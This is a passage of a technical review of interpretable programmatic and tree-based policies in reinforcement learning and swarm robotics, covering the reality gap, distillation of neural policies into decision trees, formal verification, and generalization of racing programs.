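In simulation, the networks generally did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine neural methods were significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The advanced algorithms had no useful advantage over EvoStick.

The modular methods do not always perform better. Francesca and colleagues tested Vanilla and EvoStick on five other tasks, and Vanilla was better overall. But EvoStick was better at spreading the real robots into a connected network that covered as much floor as possible, and the two were about equal at covering the arena while avoiding forbidden areas.

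All of these networks were small, and those with a layout fixed in advance had at most 14 hidden nodes. The researchers added noise to the simulated sensors and varied the starting positions, as is usual, but deliberately did not tune the simulator or the policies after seeing the real robots. Their results are strong evidence against this way of evolving small networks, but much weaker evidence about neural policies in general.

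### Overfitting to the simulator

The group explains the reversal by analogy with the bias-variance trade-off in machine learning. Suppose a program fits a model f̂ to a random sample of data, in which each value y equals a true function f(x) plus noise of variance σ². Its expected squared error on a new point is

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x)) + σ²

The first term is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the models from many samples. A straight line fitted to a curve has a large bias, no matter how much data there is. The second term, the variance, measures how much the model changes from one sample to the next. A very flexible model has little bias but a lot of variance, because it also fits the chance features of its sample.

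In the analogy, the simulator takes the place of the sample. A search that can set every weight freely may find a policy that depends on the simulator's inaccuracies. Friction is a likely example. Simulated e-pucks slip past each other and along the walls, whereas real ones get stuck, and Hasselmann and colleagues think this is why their neural swarms clustered against the walls. A search limited to twelve modules has fewer ways to exploit such errors, but the limit introduces bias because some good policies cannot be built from the modules.

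Two checks support the explanation. Francesca and colleagues combined EvoStick's network with Vanilla's search algorithm, and the combination never did better than EvoStick, so a weaker search does not explain the difference between EvoStick and Vanilla. Hasselmann and colleagues found that the random walk, which involves no optimization, scored about the same in simulation and in the arena. They conclude that the simulator is reasonably accurate and that the networks had overfitted to it.

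However, the random walk is a lenient test of the simulator. Hasselmann and colleagues report that the simulated and real robots differ more when they crowd together. Robots on a random walk tend to spread out, so they would seldom encounter the conditions that the simulator gets wrong. These experiments also don't measure the variance in the formula, which would require designing policies in many different simulators and comparing them.

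### What the tree contributed

Chocolate and Maple differ only in the form of the policy, so comparing them isolates the effect of the tree. They performed similarly in simulation and on the real robots, and both lost less performance than EvoStick in the move from one to the other. Ligot and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the modules and that the architecture is secondary.

It was also a limited test of behavior trees. Because the behaviors never return success or failure, Maple's tree is in effect a ring of up to four states, each with a single transition to the next. A tree whose actions could fail, like the delivery robot's, might behave quite differently from a state machine.

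A contest with human programmers gives better evidence on whether a readable form helps by itself. Francesca and colleagues recruited five doctoral researchers from their laboratory, each with about two years' experience in swarm robotics. Each invented one task, wrote an ordinary C++ program for a second, and assembled a state machine from Vanilla's modules for a third. They had four hours per policy and could test it only in simulation.

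On the real robots, the policies that people assembled from modules did best overall, followed by Vanilla's and then the free-form programs. This surprised the programmers, who had expected to do best without restrictions. Their free-form programs also seemed to lose more performance than the assembled policies in the move to real robots. The free-form programs were written in C++, which another programmer could read, so being readable was not enough to protect a policy from the reality gap. But only one person worked on each task with each method, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the methods.

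In a second round, Chocolate beat the human-assembled state machines as well. That round also retested a policy that Vanilla had designed earlier for the shelter task. The policy had transferred from simulation to the robots without trouble in the first round, but in the second, after the group had rebuilt the arena and the robots had aged, it did significantly worse than in simulation. The size of the reality gap can therefore change even when the policy and simulator stay the same.

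### Fewer policies or better parts

The robustness could come from the modules' restriction of the search or from the skills that experienced engineers wrote into them. If the restriction mattered most, a method with fewer possible policies should lose less performance in the move from simulation to real robots. Not counting the adjustable numbers and the destinations of the exits, Maple can fill its four conditions and four behaviors in 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) ways. Chocolate's state machine has four behaviors and room for sixteen conditions, which gives 6²⁰ (more than 3,000 trillion) ways. Yet the two methods crossed the reality gap about equally well.

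The results for the networks suggest the same thing. In Hasselmann and colleagues' study, the versions with a hidden layer had about 350 weights, compared with EvoStick's 50, and did about as badly on the real robots. Neither comparison is conclusive, because ten policies per mission are too few to detect a small difference, and the networks were already so close to the random walk that they could not have done much worse.

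Still, the number of possible policies predicts the results poorly here, so the content of the modules is the more likely cause. For instance, every module that moves the robot already contains working obstacle avoidance, while EvoStick has to evolve it in a simulator with unrealistic friction. Scheper's quadcopter results are consistent with this explanation, since only the neural policy that left the rotor speeds to a conventional controller crossed the reality gap.

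None of these studies let a network choose among the twelve modules, so the effect of using a network cannot be separated from the effect of having to learn the low-level task. Comparisons of programs with networks in racing and grid worlds have a similar confound.

The parts used to build a behavior tree can be evolved instead of written by hand. *A Hierarchical Approach to Evolving Behaviour-Trees for Swarm Control* (Montague, Hart and Paechter, 2024) first evolved small trees for parts of a foraging task, then evolved a larger tree that used them. The larger tree outperformed trees evolved from low-level nodes alone. Both policies were behavior trees, so the improvement came from the building blocks.

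The building blocks can also be neural networks. Writing modules takes expertise in swarm robotics, as Hasselmann notes in a doctoral thesis. Two members of the AutoMoDe family, *AutoMoDe-Arlequin* (2020) and Nata, avoid most of that work by evolving networks to serve as the states of a state machine. Hasselmann tested Nata on three missions in simulation and with real robots. An auditor can read in such a policy when the robot changes state, but has to observe the robot to learn what it does in each state.

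### When a tree is worth choosing

Maple's small search space helps it find a decent policy sooner. Ligot and colleagues ran Maple and Chocolate with six budgets, from 500 to 200,000 simulated missions. For each mission, they produced twenty policies per method at each budget. They tested these policies only in simulation.

In foraging, neither method beat simple random exploration with 1,000 simulated missions or fewer. At 5,000, Maple was significantly better than Chocolate, which still did no better than random exploration. At 200,000, Chocolate was significantly better than Maple. In aggregation, Maple did better at 1,000 and 5,000, and the two were similar from 10,000 up. Neither method solved aggregation, since the best median score was 0.65, or 13 of 20 robots on one patch.

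Chocolate's late lead in foraging came from a strategy that Maple's tree cannot express. The robots search only the gray floor, where the food patches are, and leave the nest whenever they stray into it. This strategy needs two exits from "explore", one for when a robot reaches black floor and one for when it reaches white.

Ligot and colleagues then tried five changes to the tree. One allowed it to negate a condition, so that "not gray" could cover both black and white. This let the researchers write the better strategy by hand, but the search did not find it in 50,000 simulated missions. The strategy fails if the condition's probability of responding is even slightly below 1, so the search could not improve towards it gradually. Another change reversed the roles of the sequence and fallback nodes. It improved on Maple in aggregation but did no better than random exploration in foraging.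 None of the five changes beat Maple on both missions.

### Reading and repairing a swarm's tree

In *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, Jones, Studley and colleagues used genetic programming to evolve a behavior tree for foraging with kilobots, which are small, very simple robots. The tree's actions were basic commands such as "move forward" and "turn left", without ready-made skills like Maple's. The tree performed the task in simulation and on real robots. The researchers also examined its structure and describe it as compact and understandable.

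A year later, Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019), in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, moved the search onto the robots, using nine with enough computing power to evolve trees while the swarm was operating. Some runs produced very fit trees in less than 15 minutes. The researchers then simplified one of the trees, worked out how it functioned, and used what they learned to improve its performance significantly. They went further than the DelFly's designers, who had adjusted their tree mainly to restore the behavior it had shown in simulation. However, the evidence comes from only one tree, and the people who interpreted it were specialists.

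Part of a tree's behavior can also be missing from its diagram. To aggregate, a robot has to stop once it reaches a black patch. In four of Ligot and colleagues' five variants, most of the evolved trees had no "stop" action. They relied on the e-puck's default of standing still whenever no action receives a tick. Someone who knew what every node did, but didn't know this default, would predict that the robot keeps moving.

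More recently, *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) used a language model to turn spoken or typed instructions into behavior trees for a simulated swarm. The model may use only actions and conditions from an approved list, and a conventional program rejects any tree that is malformed or contains any other node. Without examples in the prompt, none of the original model's trees passed this check, but 72 percent passed after additional training on 2,063 synthetic examples. With two examples in the prompt, 98 percent of the further-trained model's trees passed.

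A tree that passes may still be the wrong one for the instruction. Majeed and Majid measured how closely the trees resembled reference answers, but a close match doesn't show that the swarm would carry out its mission well. They also leave formal verification of safety for future work. The approved list limits what a tree can contain, but actions that are harmless individually can still cause harm when combined in a sequence.

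## Atari games: decision trees distilled from networks

The swarm networks were tiny and did badly on real robots. Neural policies for Atari games, a standard set of tests from an early home console, are much stronger. In Pong, a tennis game in which each player moves a paddle up and down, a neural policy can win every match 21 to 0 using only the screen image as input.

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error on tasks like Atari games. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried one method on CartPole, a far easier task than Pong. After 200,000 trial runs, the method had reached a reward of only 104 out of 200. Distillation instead uses reinforcement learning to produce a good neural policy, then copies that policy with an ordinary tree-fitting algorithm.

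### Behavior cloning and its errors

The simplest form of distillation is behavior cloning. A program runs the network, records each state and the network's action, and fits a tree that predicts the action from the state. The usual fitting algorithm, CART, splits the data by the single test that best separates the recorded actions, then repeats this on each part until the tree reaches a size limit.

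The weakness of this method is that the tree's own actions determine which states it meets next. Suppose the tree makes a mistake and leaves the paddle lower than the network ever would. The recording contains no such state, so the next action is little better than a guess and may make the situation worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let J be the expected total cost over T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and let ε be the probability that the copy errs in a state from the expert's own runs. Then

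J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

T is squared because the copy can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and each mistake can spoil the steps that follow. If ε is 0.001 and an episode has 200 steps, the copy should make 0.2 mistakes on average along the expert's path, but the extra loss can be as high as 40. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

Ross and colleagues saw the effect in Super Mario Bros., where their expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never included Mario standing right against one. The cloned policy sometimes got that close and then stayed stuck. Adding more recordings did not help, because they contained more of the same states.

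### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to a tree and a network, it works as follows:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree, and record the states it gets into.
3. For each of those states, compute the action that the network would have chosen.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and fit a new tree.
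5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the tree that performs best in tests.

The data now include the tree's own mistakes and how the network recovers from them. The tree's extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is its error rate in the states it visits itself and u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the network takes over afterwards. If the network can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake loses the game, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

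Ross and colleagues tested DAgger by training a linear controller to imitate a human driver in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. With behavior cloning, the controller kept falling off no matter how many laps the human recorded, but after 15 rounds of DAgger it never fell. The third step, labeling, is tedious for a human expert, who has to label thousands of situations that the controller got into, but a network can do it automatically. In their later study of small policies, Kohler and colleagues also found that DAgger beat behavior cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots.

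### VIPER: weighting the states that matter

DAgger treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues changed this in VIPER, which weights each state by

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s, and the second term is the return after the worst action in s. The weight is therefore the most return that a wrong action in s could lose.

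A made-up example with two states and two actions shows the effect. The ball is far away in one state and about to pass the paddle in the other.

| State | Visits | Q(up) | Q(down) | Network's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 90 | 79.8 | 80.0 | down | 0.2 |
| Ball about to pass | 10 | 80.0 | 20.0 | up | 60 |

Suppose the tree is so small that both states end up in the same leaf, which can hold only one action. Without weights, CART picks "down" because that matches the network in 90 of 100 visits. The other ten visits lose 10 × 60 = 600 points of return. With weights, the total error is 600 for "down" and 90 × 0.2 = 18 for "up", so CART picks "up". The tree then matches the network in only 10 of 100 visits, but it loses 18 points of return instead of 600.

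VIPER leaves CART unchanged and samples training examples in proportion to their weights. A visit to the second state is then 300 times as likely to enter the training data as a visit to the first. With three or more actions, the weight can overstate the harm of a mistake, because it is based on the worst action even when the tree's mistake would be harmless. In theory, the weighting removes the factor u from DAgger's guarantee, but this result requires a learning algorithm with properties that CART lacks, so the method is a heuristic for trees.

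The example also shows that fidelity can be a poor guide to performance. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a policy that differs from the best one in a single state earns nothing, while a policy that agrees with it in a single state earns nearly the maximum. Weighting gives up agreement in states where a wrong action loses little reward. That suits a tree that will replace the network, but not one meant to describe a network still in control, because an auditor using the example's weighted tree would mispredict the network's action nine times out of ten.

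On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that scored 21.0, the maximum, matching the network it imitated. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. The simulated robot HalfCheetah required a much larger tree, which had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. This fits Ringer and Tokic's suspicion that their own trees were too small for such robots.

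However, VIPER's size advantage may depend on the setup. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on Pong and found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size did about equally well. They suggest several reasons, including inaccurate Q values and the difference in size limits. Bastani and colleagues limited a tree's depth, which lets CART fill every level with branches, whereas Kohler and colleagues limited the number of leaves.

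### How a solver checks a tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly for formal verification. The simplest property they checked is robustness, which is how far every input can change from a given state before the policy might choose a different action.

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a region bounded by the tests on the path to it. Suppose the ball is at height 48, the paddle is at height 41, and the tree's action is "stay". Another leaf, with the action "up", applies when the ball is above 50 and the paddle is at 40 or below. To reach that leaf, the ball's height must change by 2 and the paddle's by 1, so its distance is 2, the larger of the two changes. The solver calculates this distance for every leaf with a different action and takes the smallest. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, so this is quick. Bastani and colleagues computed the smallest distance for five random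 states of Atari Pong, in just under 2.9 seconds each.

A robust policy can still choose bad actions. For example, a tree that always outputs "stay" is perfectly robust but loses every match. To prove that a policy wins, or at least never loses, a solver also needs the rules for how the game moves from one state to the next. Bastani and colleagues did not have those rules as equations for the Atari version, so they proved the stronger property for a toy version of Pong, in which the ball bounces off three walls and a single paddle guards the fourth side.

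The toy game's rules are linear within each region of states, and so is a tree's action. This makes it possible to write 40 steps of play as one long logical formula. A general-purpose solver, Z3, then looks for a sequence of states that meets three conditions at once:

- The ball starts in the upper half of the screen.
- Each state follows from the last by the tree's action and the rules of the game.
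- The ball does not return to the upper half within 40 steps.

If no such sequence exists, the ball always comes back, the same argument applies again from there, and the policy never loses. Forty is the time the slowest permitted ball takes to go down the screen and back up.

The first tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score in 50 test games, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The neural policy did not have this fault, so distillation had introduced it, although nobody could say whether the network had other faults. Bastani and colleagues found they could fix the dis­tilled policy either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that region or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses.

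The proofs for CartPole were more limited. In 1.5 seconds, a solver proved that a tree with one test and two leaves keeps the pole up for the first ten time steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. Neither that tree nor the network it was distilled from was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the upright position, so Bastani and colleagues distilled another tree from a conventional controller to prove stability.

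### Why networks are harder, and how far verification has come

In many networks, each unit outputs a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is also linear within regions, but each unit can be on or off, so 50 units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on the same inputs as their Pong tree and measured its robustness at the same five states with Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour.

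Those times are weak evidence about networks today. They come from different software than the tree's times, which is why Kohler and colleagues reject such comparisons, and network verifiers have also improved a great deal. The best current tools compute a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. If the final output's range is too wide to prove the property, they split the problem into cases, such as a certain unit being on or off, and bound each case separately. Graphics processors can handle many cases in parallel.

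*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between tools for verifying neural networks. The winner settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. One regular benchmark is a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, and another network, in a secondary track, has 138 million parameters. But the properties checked for very large networks are usually local, such as whether small changes to one photograph can change its label. Kaulen and colleagues still call network verification an open problem. Three of the seven tools gave some wrong answers or failed to support them with a valid counterexample, and some counterexamples held on one computer but not on another because of rounding.

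A policy is harder to verify than a single output, because each action changes the next input. In the 2026 edition of a separate contest for neural controllers connected to a model of the system they control, four tools worked on 12 problems, according to EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026). Trees are also hard to verify over long sequences of decisions. A tree with 16 leaves, the size of the toy Pong tree, has 16⁴⁰ conceivable paths through 40 steps, and the solver succeeds only because it can rule out most of them early.

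### Smaller trees with better tests

Few people would want to read a tree with 769 nodes, even though it may be easy to verify. INTERPRETER, a 2024 system by Kohler and colleagues, produces trees with 16 to 64 nodes and prints them as Python programs made of nested if-statements.

Most of the saving comes from a change in the tests. An ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a fixed number. But in Pong, the agent needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle, which depends on two features. An ordinary tree has to approximate this comparison with a series of tests, such as whether the ball is above 20 and the paddle below 20, then whether the ball is above 30 and the paddle below 30. INTERPRETER also allows tests on the difference between two features, so a single test such as "ball.y − player.y ≤ 0" can replace the whole series. On the Atari games, no tree of a similar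 size with ordinary tests came close to the network's performance.

The drawback is that there are many more candidate tests, roughly p² for p features. INTERPRETER first removes features that never change, such as the position of a ladder. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this cuts the number of features from 172 to 54. Without this step, the tree-fitting program ran out of memory on the games with the most objects.

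The 16-node programs outperformed the network on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat it on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. These scores are relative to the network, so a program can match a weak network without playing well. Kohler and colleagues' later study used a fixed target score instead, and no small policy of any kind solved Seaquest.

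In tests on simulated robots, the programs matched the network on HalfCheetah and a swimming robot but failed on Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. A tree with 64 nodes has about 32 leaves, each with one fixed setting for every motor. That is probably too coarse for a robot that must constantly correct its balance to avoid falling.

### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

Small decision trees have led researchers to a fault in Pong agents that had gone unnoticed because the agents scored well. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that start from a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and color. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER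 distills that network into a decision tree.

The tree for Pong mostly tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The agent still wins because the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a short delay, and the correlation between the two heights is above 99 percent. The ball also flickers on screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal. The agent had learned a shortcut that works only as long as the opponent behaves this way.

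To test this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues used modified versions of Pong. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In another, it stands still after returning the ball. Agents that had mastered the original game, including ordinary neural policies that play from the screen image, fell to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible.

Importance maps, a common inspection tool, highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Earlier maps of the neural policies had marked the ball and both paddles, which looked reasonable, but such maps do not show how a network uses each object. The tree showed how the objects were used, at least by the agent it controlled.

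The tree cannot prove that the image-based networks failed for the same reason, because they are separate policies. A screen without an opponent is also unlike anything in the networks' training, and that alone could make them fail. The version with the motionless opponent is a cleaner test because everything stays visible, and many policies fail there too. The researchers got the idea of hiding the opponent from reading the tree, although anyone could have run that test and seen the scores collapse without a tree.

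Delfosse and colleagues corrected the agent by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agent could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent, mainly by returning steep shots that are hard to reach.

### Repairs without retraining

One of the six tests in INTERPRETER's program for Pong relied on the same shortcut. Kohler and colleagues replaced "Enemy.y" with "Ball.y" in that test, without any retraining. The edited program did as well as before on the original game and no longer lost performance when the opponent stood still.

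They also edited a Seaquest policy to correct a fault that came from the reward. Under the rules in the game's manual, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but picking one up earns no points, so the learned policies shot enemies and did not bring the divers to the surface. They added a first line to the 32-node program that sends the submarine up whenever it has a diver on board. The share of games in which it rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent.

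On Tennis, no single program of up to 64 nodes matched the network. Play differs depending on which side of the net the agent is on, so the researchers distilled a 32-node program for each side and added a test that chooses between them. This combination did better than a single 64-node program.

All three edits relied on knowledge of the game, and each affected a clearly separate part of the behavior. The researchers also ran the edited program to confirm the result, as Ringer and Tokic had to do after each round of pruning.

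A readable program can hide the reasoning of the policy it imitates, as another example from Kohler and colleagues shows. They distilled an agricultural expert's fertilizer schedule, which gives a set amount of nitrogen on each of three days after planting, into a program. In testing, the program chose the same action as the expert every time, a fidelity of 100 percent. Yet its first condition subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen, despite their different units, and compares the result with −17.5. An agronomist confirmed that the program used sensible features. But the expert's schedule depends only on the date, while the program also depends on nitrogen, so the two could choose different actions in an unusual season that the testing did not cover.

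### Learning the tree directly

The main objection to distillation is that the tree is never trained on the task itself. Reinforcement learning improves the network, and whatever the tree fails to copy is lost. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, call this information loss and propose SYMPOL, which trains the tree by reinforcement learning from the start.

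The obstacle is that standard training methods work by gradients: they estimate how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the reward. A test such as "x > 3" gives either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the threshold usually has no effect at all. SYMPOL writes each test as

test = round(σ(x − threshold))

where σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. When the policy acts, the rounding applies, so it is an ordinary decision tree at every moment of training. When the algorithm computes its corrections, it skips the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve. A neural network estimates the value of each state during training, but the finished policy does not need it.

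To measure the loss, Marton and colleagues compared the reward of the trained model with that of the final tree. They express the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread. Values above 0.8 count as large. For distilled trees, d was 3.4 at a depth of five levels and 2.5 at a depth of eight. For SYMPOL it was −0.02, effectively zero, because the trained model and the final tree are the same.

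The rewards themselves are less one-sided. Each figure below is an average over 25 test episodes, and higher is better.

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar landing | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

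SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning. They clearly outperformed the distilled trees on lunar landing and Pendulum, but performed far worse than the network on lunar landing. Avoiding information loss guarantees only that the tree is as good as the trained policy, which may be poor.

The distilled trees in this comparison may also be weaker than necessary. Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree, with only 32 leaves, averaged 206 on a lunar-landing task, far above every tree in the table, though details of the task may differ. INTERPRETER's small programs also did as well as the networks they were distilled from on the classic control tasks. Distillation therefore doesn't always lose much performance, and the size of the loss seems to depend largely on the tests available to the tree and on how the distillation is done.

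Trees performed best in grid worlds, where the features are categories such as "wall" or "lava". In one maze with a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, the better of the two distilled trees 0.799 and the network 0.760.

Marton and colleagues used another grid world to look for a shortcut like the one in Pong. The agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. The learned tree had rules for keeping an empty square on the agent's left and for not stepping into lava, but none for finding the goal. The researchers concluded that the agent was just following the wall. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did the neural policies. After they retrained the agent with random positions, the new tree contained tests for the goal and solved the varied mazes.

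### Where the features come from

None of these trees takes a screen image as input. Something else must find the ball before a tree can apply a test such as "ball.y − player.y ≤ 0". Both INTERPRETER and the three-stage agents of Delfosse and colleagues get object positions from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the game's memory. A robot with a camera has no such memory to read, so it would need a detector, usually a neural network, and a proof about the tree would hold only if the detector's output is right.

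Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector that missed an object 5 percent of the time and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Agents trained with this detector did about as well as those trained without the errors on every game except Kangaroo. However, those agents used a network to choose actions from the object list, so the test does not show how well a tree would perform with the same errors.

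The trees also rely heavily on the features they are given. When the researchers removed the ready-made relations, such as distance, the trees got worse on six of nine games, while the networks got significantly worse on only one. Unlike a network, a tree that tests one feature at a time cannot compute a distance itself. With the relations included, the trees did at least as well as image-based neural policies on all nine games. That comparison favors the trees, because the neural policies also had to learn to recognize objects. On some games, the researchers also helped the trees by removing irrelevant features and adding rewards. In Skiing, the agents with this help reached human scores, while those without it did worse than random play.

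A tree cannot respond to anything missing from its list of features. Kohler and colleagues point out that a Seaquest policy cannot manage its oxygen if the list omits the oxygen gauge, and that object detectors tend to treat the walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze as background. Leaving out a feature can also be useful. Bastani and colleagues described Pong only by the motion of the ball and the player's own paddle, so their tree could not have followed the opponent's paddle.

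## Racing, grid worlds and parking: do programs generalize better?

The neural Pong policies failed once the opponent became invisible, a situation unlike any in their training. Researchers call such situations out-of-distribution and have often reported that programmatic policies handle them better than neural ones. The usual explanation is that a short program has little room to store details specific to its training tasks. If a car's program contains only rules for holding a certain speed and staying near the middle of the road, those rules should work on other roads too.

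Much of the evidence comes from three test beds: car racing, a robot on a grid, and a car leaving a tight parking space. In each, researchers trained policies on some tasks and tested them on others without further training. In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, which began as a workshop paper in 2025, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues repeated all three comparisons and found that modest changes to how the networks were trained removed much of the programs' advantage.

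### A racing program that uses two sensors

TORCS is an open-source racing simulator. In the version used here, a policy reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and the acceleration. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, built their programs from PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up three terms: the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the latest change in the error, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A program may also contain if-then-else conditions that switch between controllers. This is the acceleration program that the search found, rewritten for easier reading:

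```
if TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001:  target = 0.44
otherwise:                                target = 0.40

error        = target - RPM
acceleration =  3.97 * error
             +  0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - current RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the middle of the track, and RPM is the engine speed. Suppose the engine has been running steadily at 0.42. In the middle of the track, the error is 0.02, so the acceleration is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.08. Away from the middle, the error is −0.02 and the acceleration is about −0.08. The car therefore speeds up when it is centered and eases off when it is not. The program ignores the other 27 sensors.

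The search method is called NDPS. A small edit to a program can change its reward abruptly, which makes it hard to search by reward alone, so NDPS uses a neural policy as a guide. It first trains a network N with DDPG, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions. It then looks for the program e that minimizes

d = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖

where the sum runs over a collection of recorded sensor histories h. At each round NDPS generates programs with a structure similar to the current one, tunes their numbers and keeps the one closest to the network. It then adds situations from a lap driven by that program, as in DAgger, and repeats until the reward stops rising.

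Without the added situations, or without a template that limited programs to PID controllers and conditions, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete the race. The if-statements mattered less. Programs without them were only 0.04 seconds slower per lap on the easier training track and about six seconds slower on the harder one, Aalborg.

The network was faster on the tracks where it had trained, but it finished none of the others. These are the average lap times:

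| Track | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 54 s | 62 s |
| G-Track-2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 101 s |
| E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 112 s |
| Aalborg (training) | 110 s | 159 s |
| Alpine-2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 197 s |
| Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 200 s |

A lap of Ruudskogen is 3,274 meters, so the network came within 42 meters of completing one. The program also steered far more smoothly, and it coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors used by the acceleration program failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 meters on G-Track-1 before crashing, while the network drove 21 meters.

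### Programs that improve on their teacher

A program that copies a neural network also copies its failures. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Verma, Le and colleagues replaced one-time copying with a loop called PROPEL. It starts with a program π and adds a small neural correction f, so that in state s the car acts on π(s) + λf(s), where λ sets the size of the correction. Reinforcement learning trains f while π stays fixed. PROPEL then distills the sum into a new program and repeats the process.

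The researchers ran each method 25 times on each of five tracks. NDPS programs crashed on their training tracks exactly as often as the DDPG networks, from 24 percent of runs on the easiest track to 92 percent on Alpine-2. PROPEL's programs crashed in 4 to 16 percent. However, PROPEL started from a simple hand-written controller that was very slow but never crashed on any track. When it started from neural policies instead, it too failed on several tracks. Some of its reliability therefore came from the hand-written controller, which the networks did not have.

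Five tracks give 20 pairs of a training track and a different test track. At least half of PROPEL's programs finished the test track in 10 of those pairs. At least half of the networks did so in 2, and in both they were faster than the programs. But 8 of the 20 pairs involve training on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, where most networks never learned to complete a lap, so those pairs are weak evidence about generalization. In the other 12, at least half of the programs finished in 5 pairs, and at least half of the networks in 2.

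### A more cautious reward

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks crashed on new tracks because training had made them too fast. A car that can take every bend of its training track at full speed never learns to slow down for a sharper one. They kept DDPG and the 29 sensors but lowered a weight in the reward from 1 to 0.5, which made the networks drive more slowly.

| Training track | Networks trained | Learned to complete laps | Of these, finished the unseen tracks |
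|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | 30 | 13 | 76% on G-Track-2, 69% on E-Road |
| Aalborg | 15 | 4 | all, on both Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen |

With the original reward, every network crashed on the unseen tracks. The neural form is therefore not what prevented the earlier networks from generalizing. Training them is still unreliable, though. Only about a third of all networks trained on G-Track-1, and about a quarter of those trained on Aalborg, could finish either new track, including in both totals the networks that never learned their own track. NDPS succeeded on the unseen tracks in all three of its runs, but it needs a competent network to copy, so networks that fail to learn are a problem for it too.

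Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs generalized because the search had not optimized them very well, and that faster programs would crash on new tracks too. PROPEL's results offer some support. A second version of PROPEL produced decision trees with numerical outputs instead of PID programs. The trees were faster on all five training tracks and generalized worse than the PID programs but better than the networks. This evidence is weak because the trees and PID programs differ in form as well as speed.

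### Karel on larger grids

Karel is a programming language for teaching beginners. Its programs control a robot that moves around a grid with walls, picking up and putting down markers. The robot has five actions, such as "move" and "turn left", and perceives only its immediate surroundings, such as whether the cell in front is clear. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues searched for Karel programs that solve tasks such as climbing a staircase or escaping from a maze.

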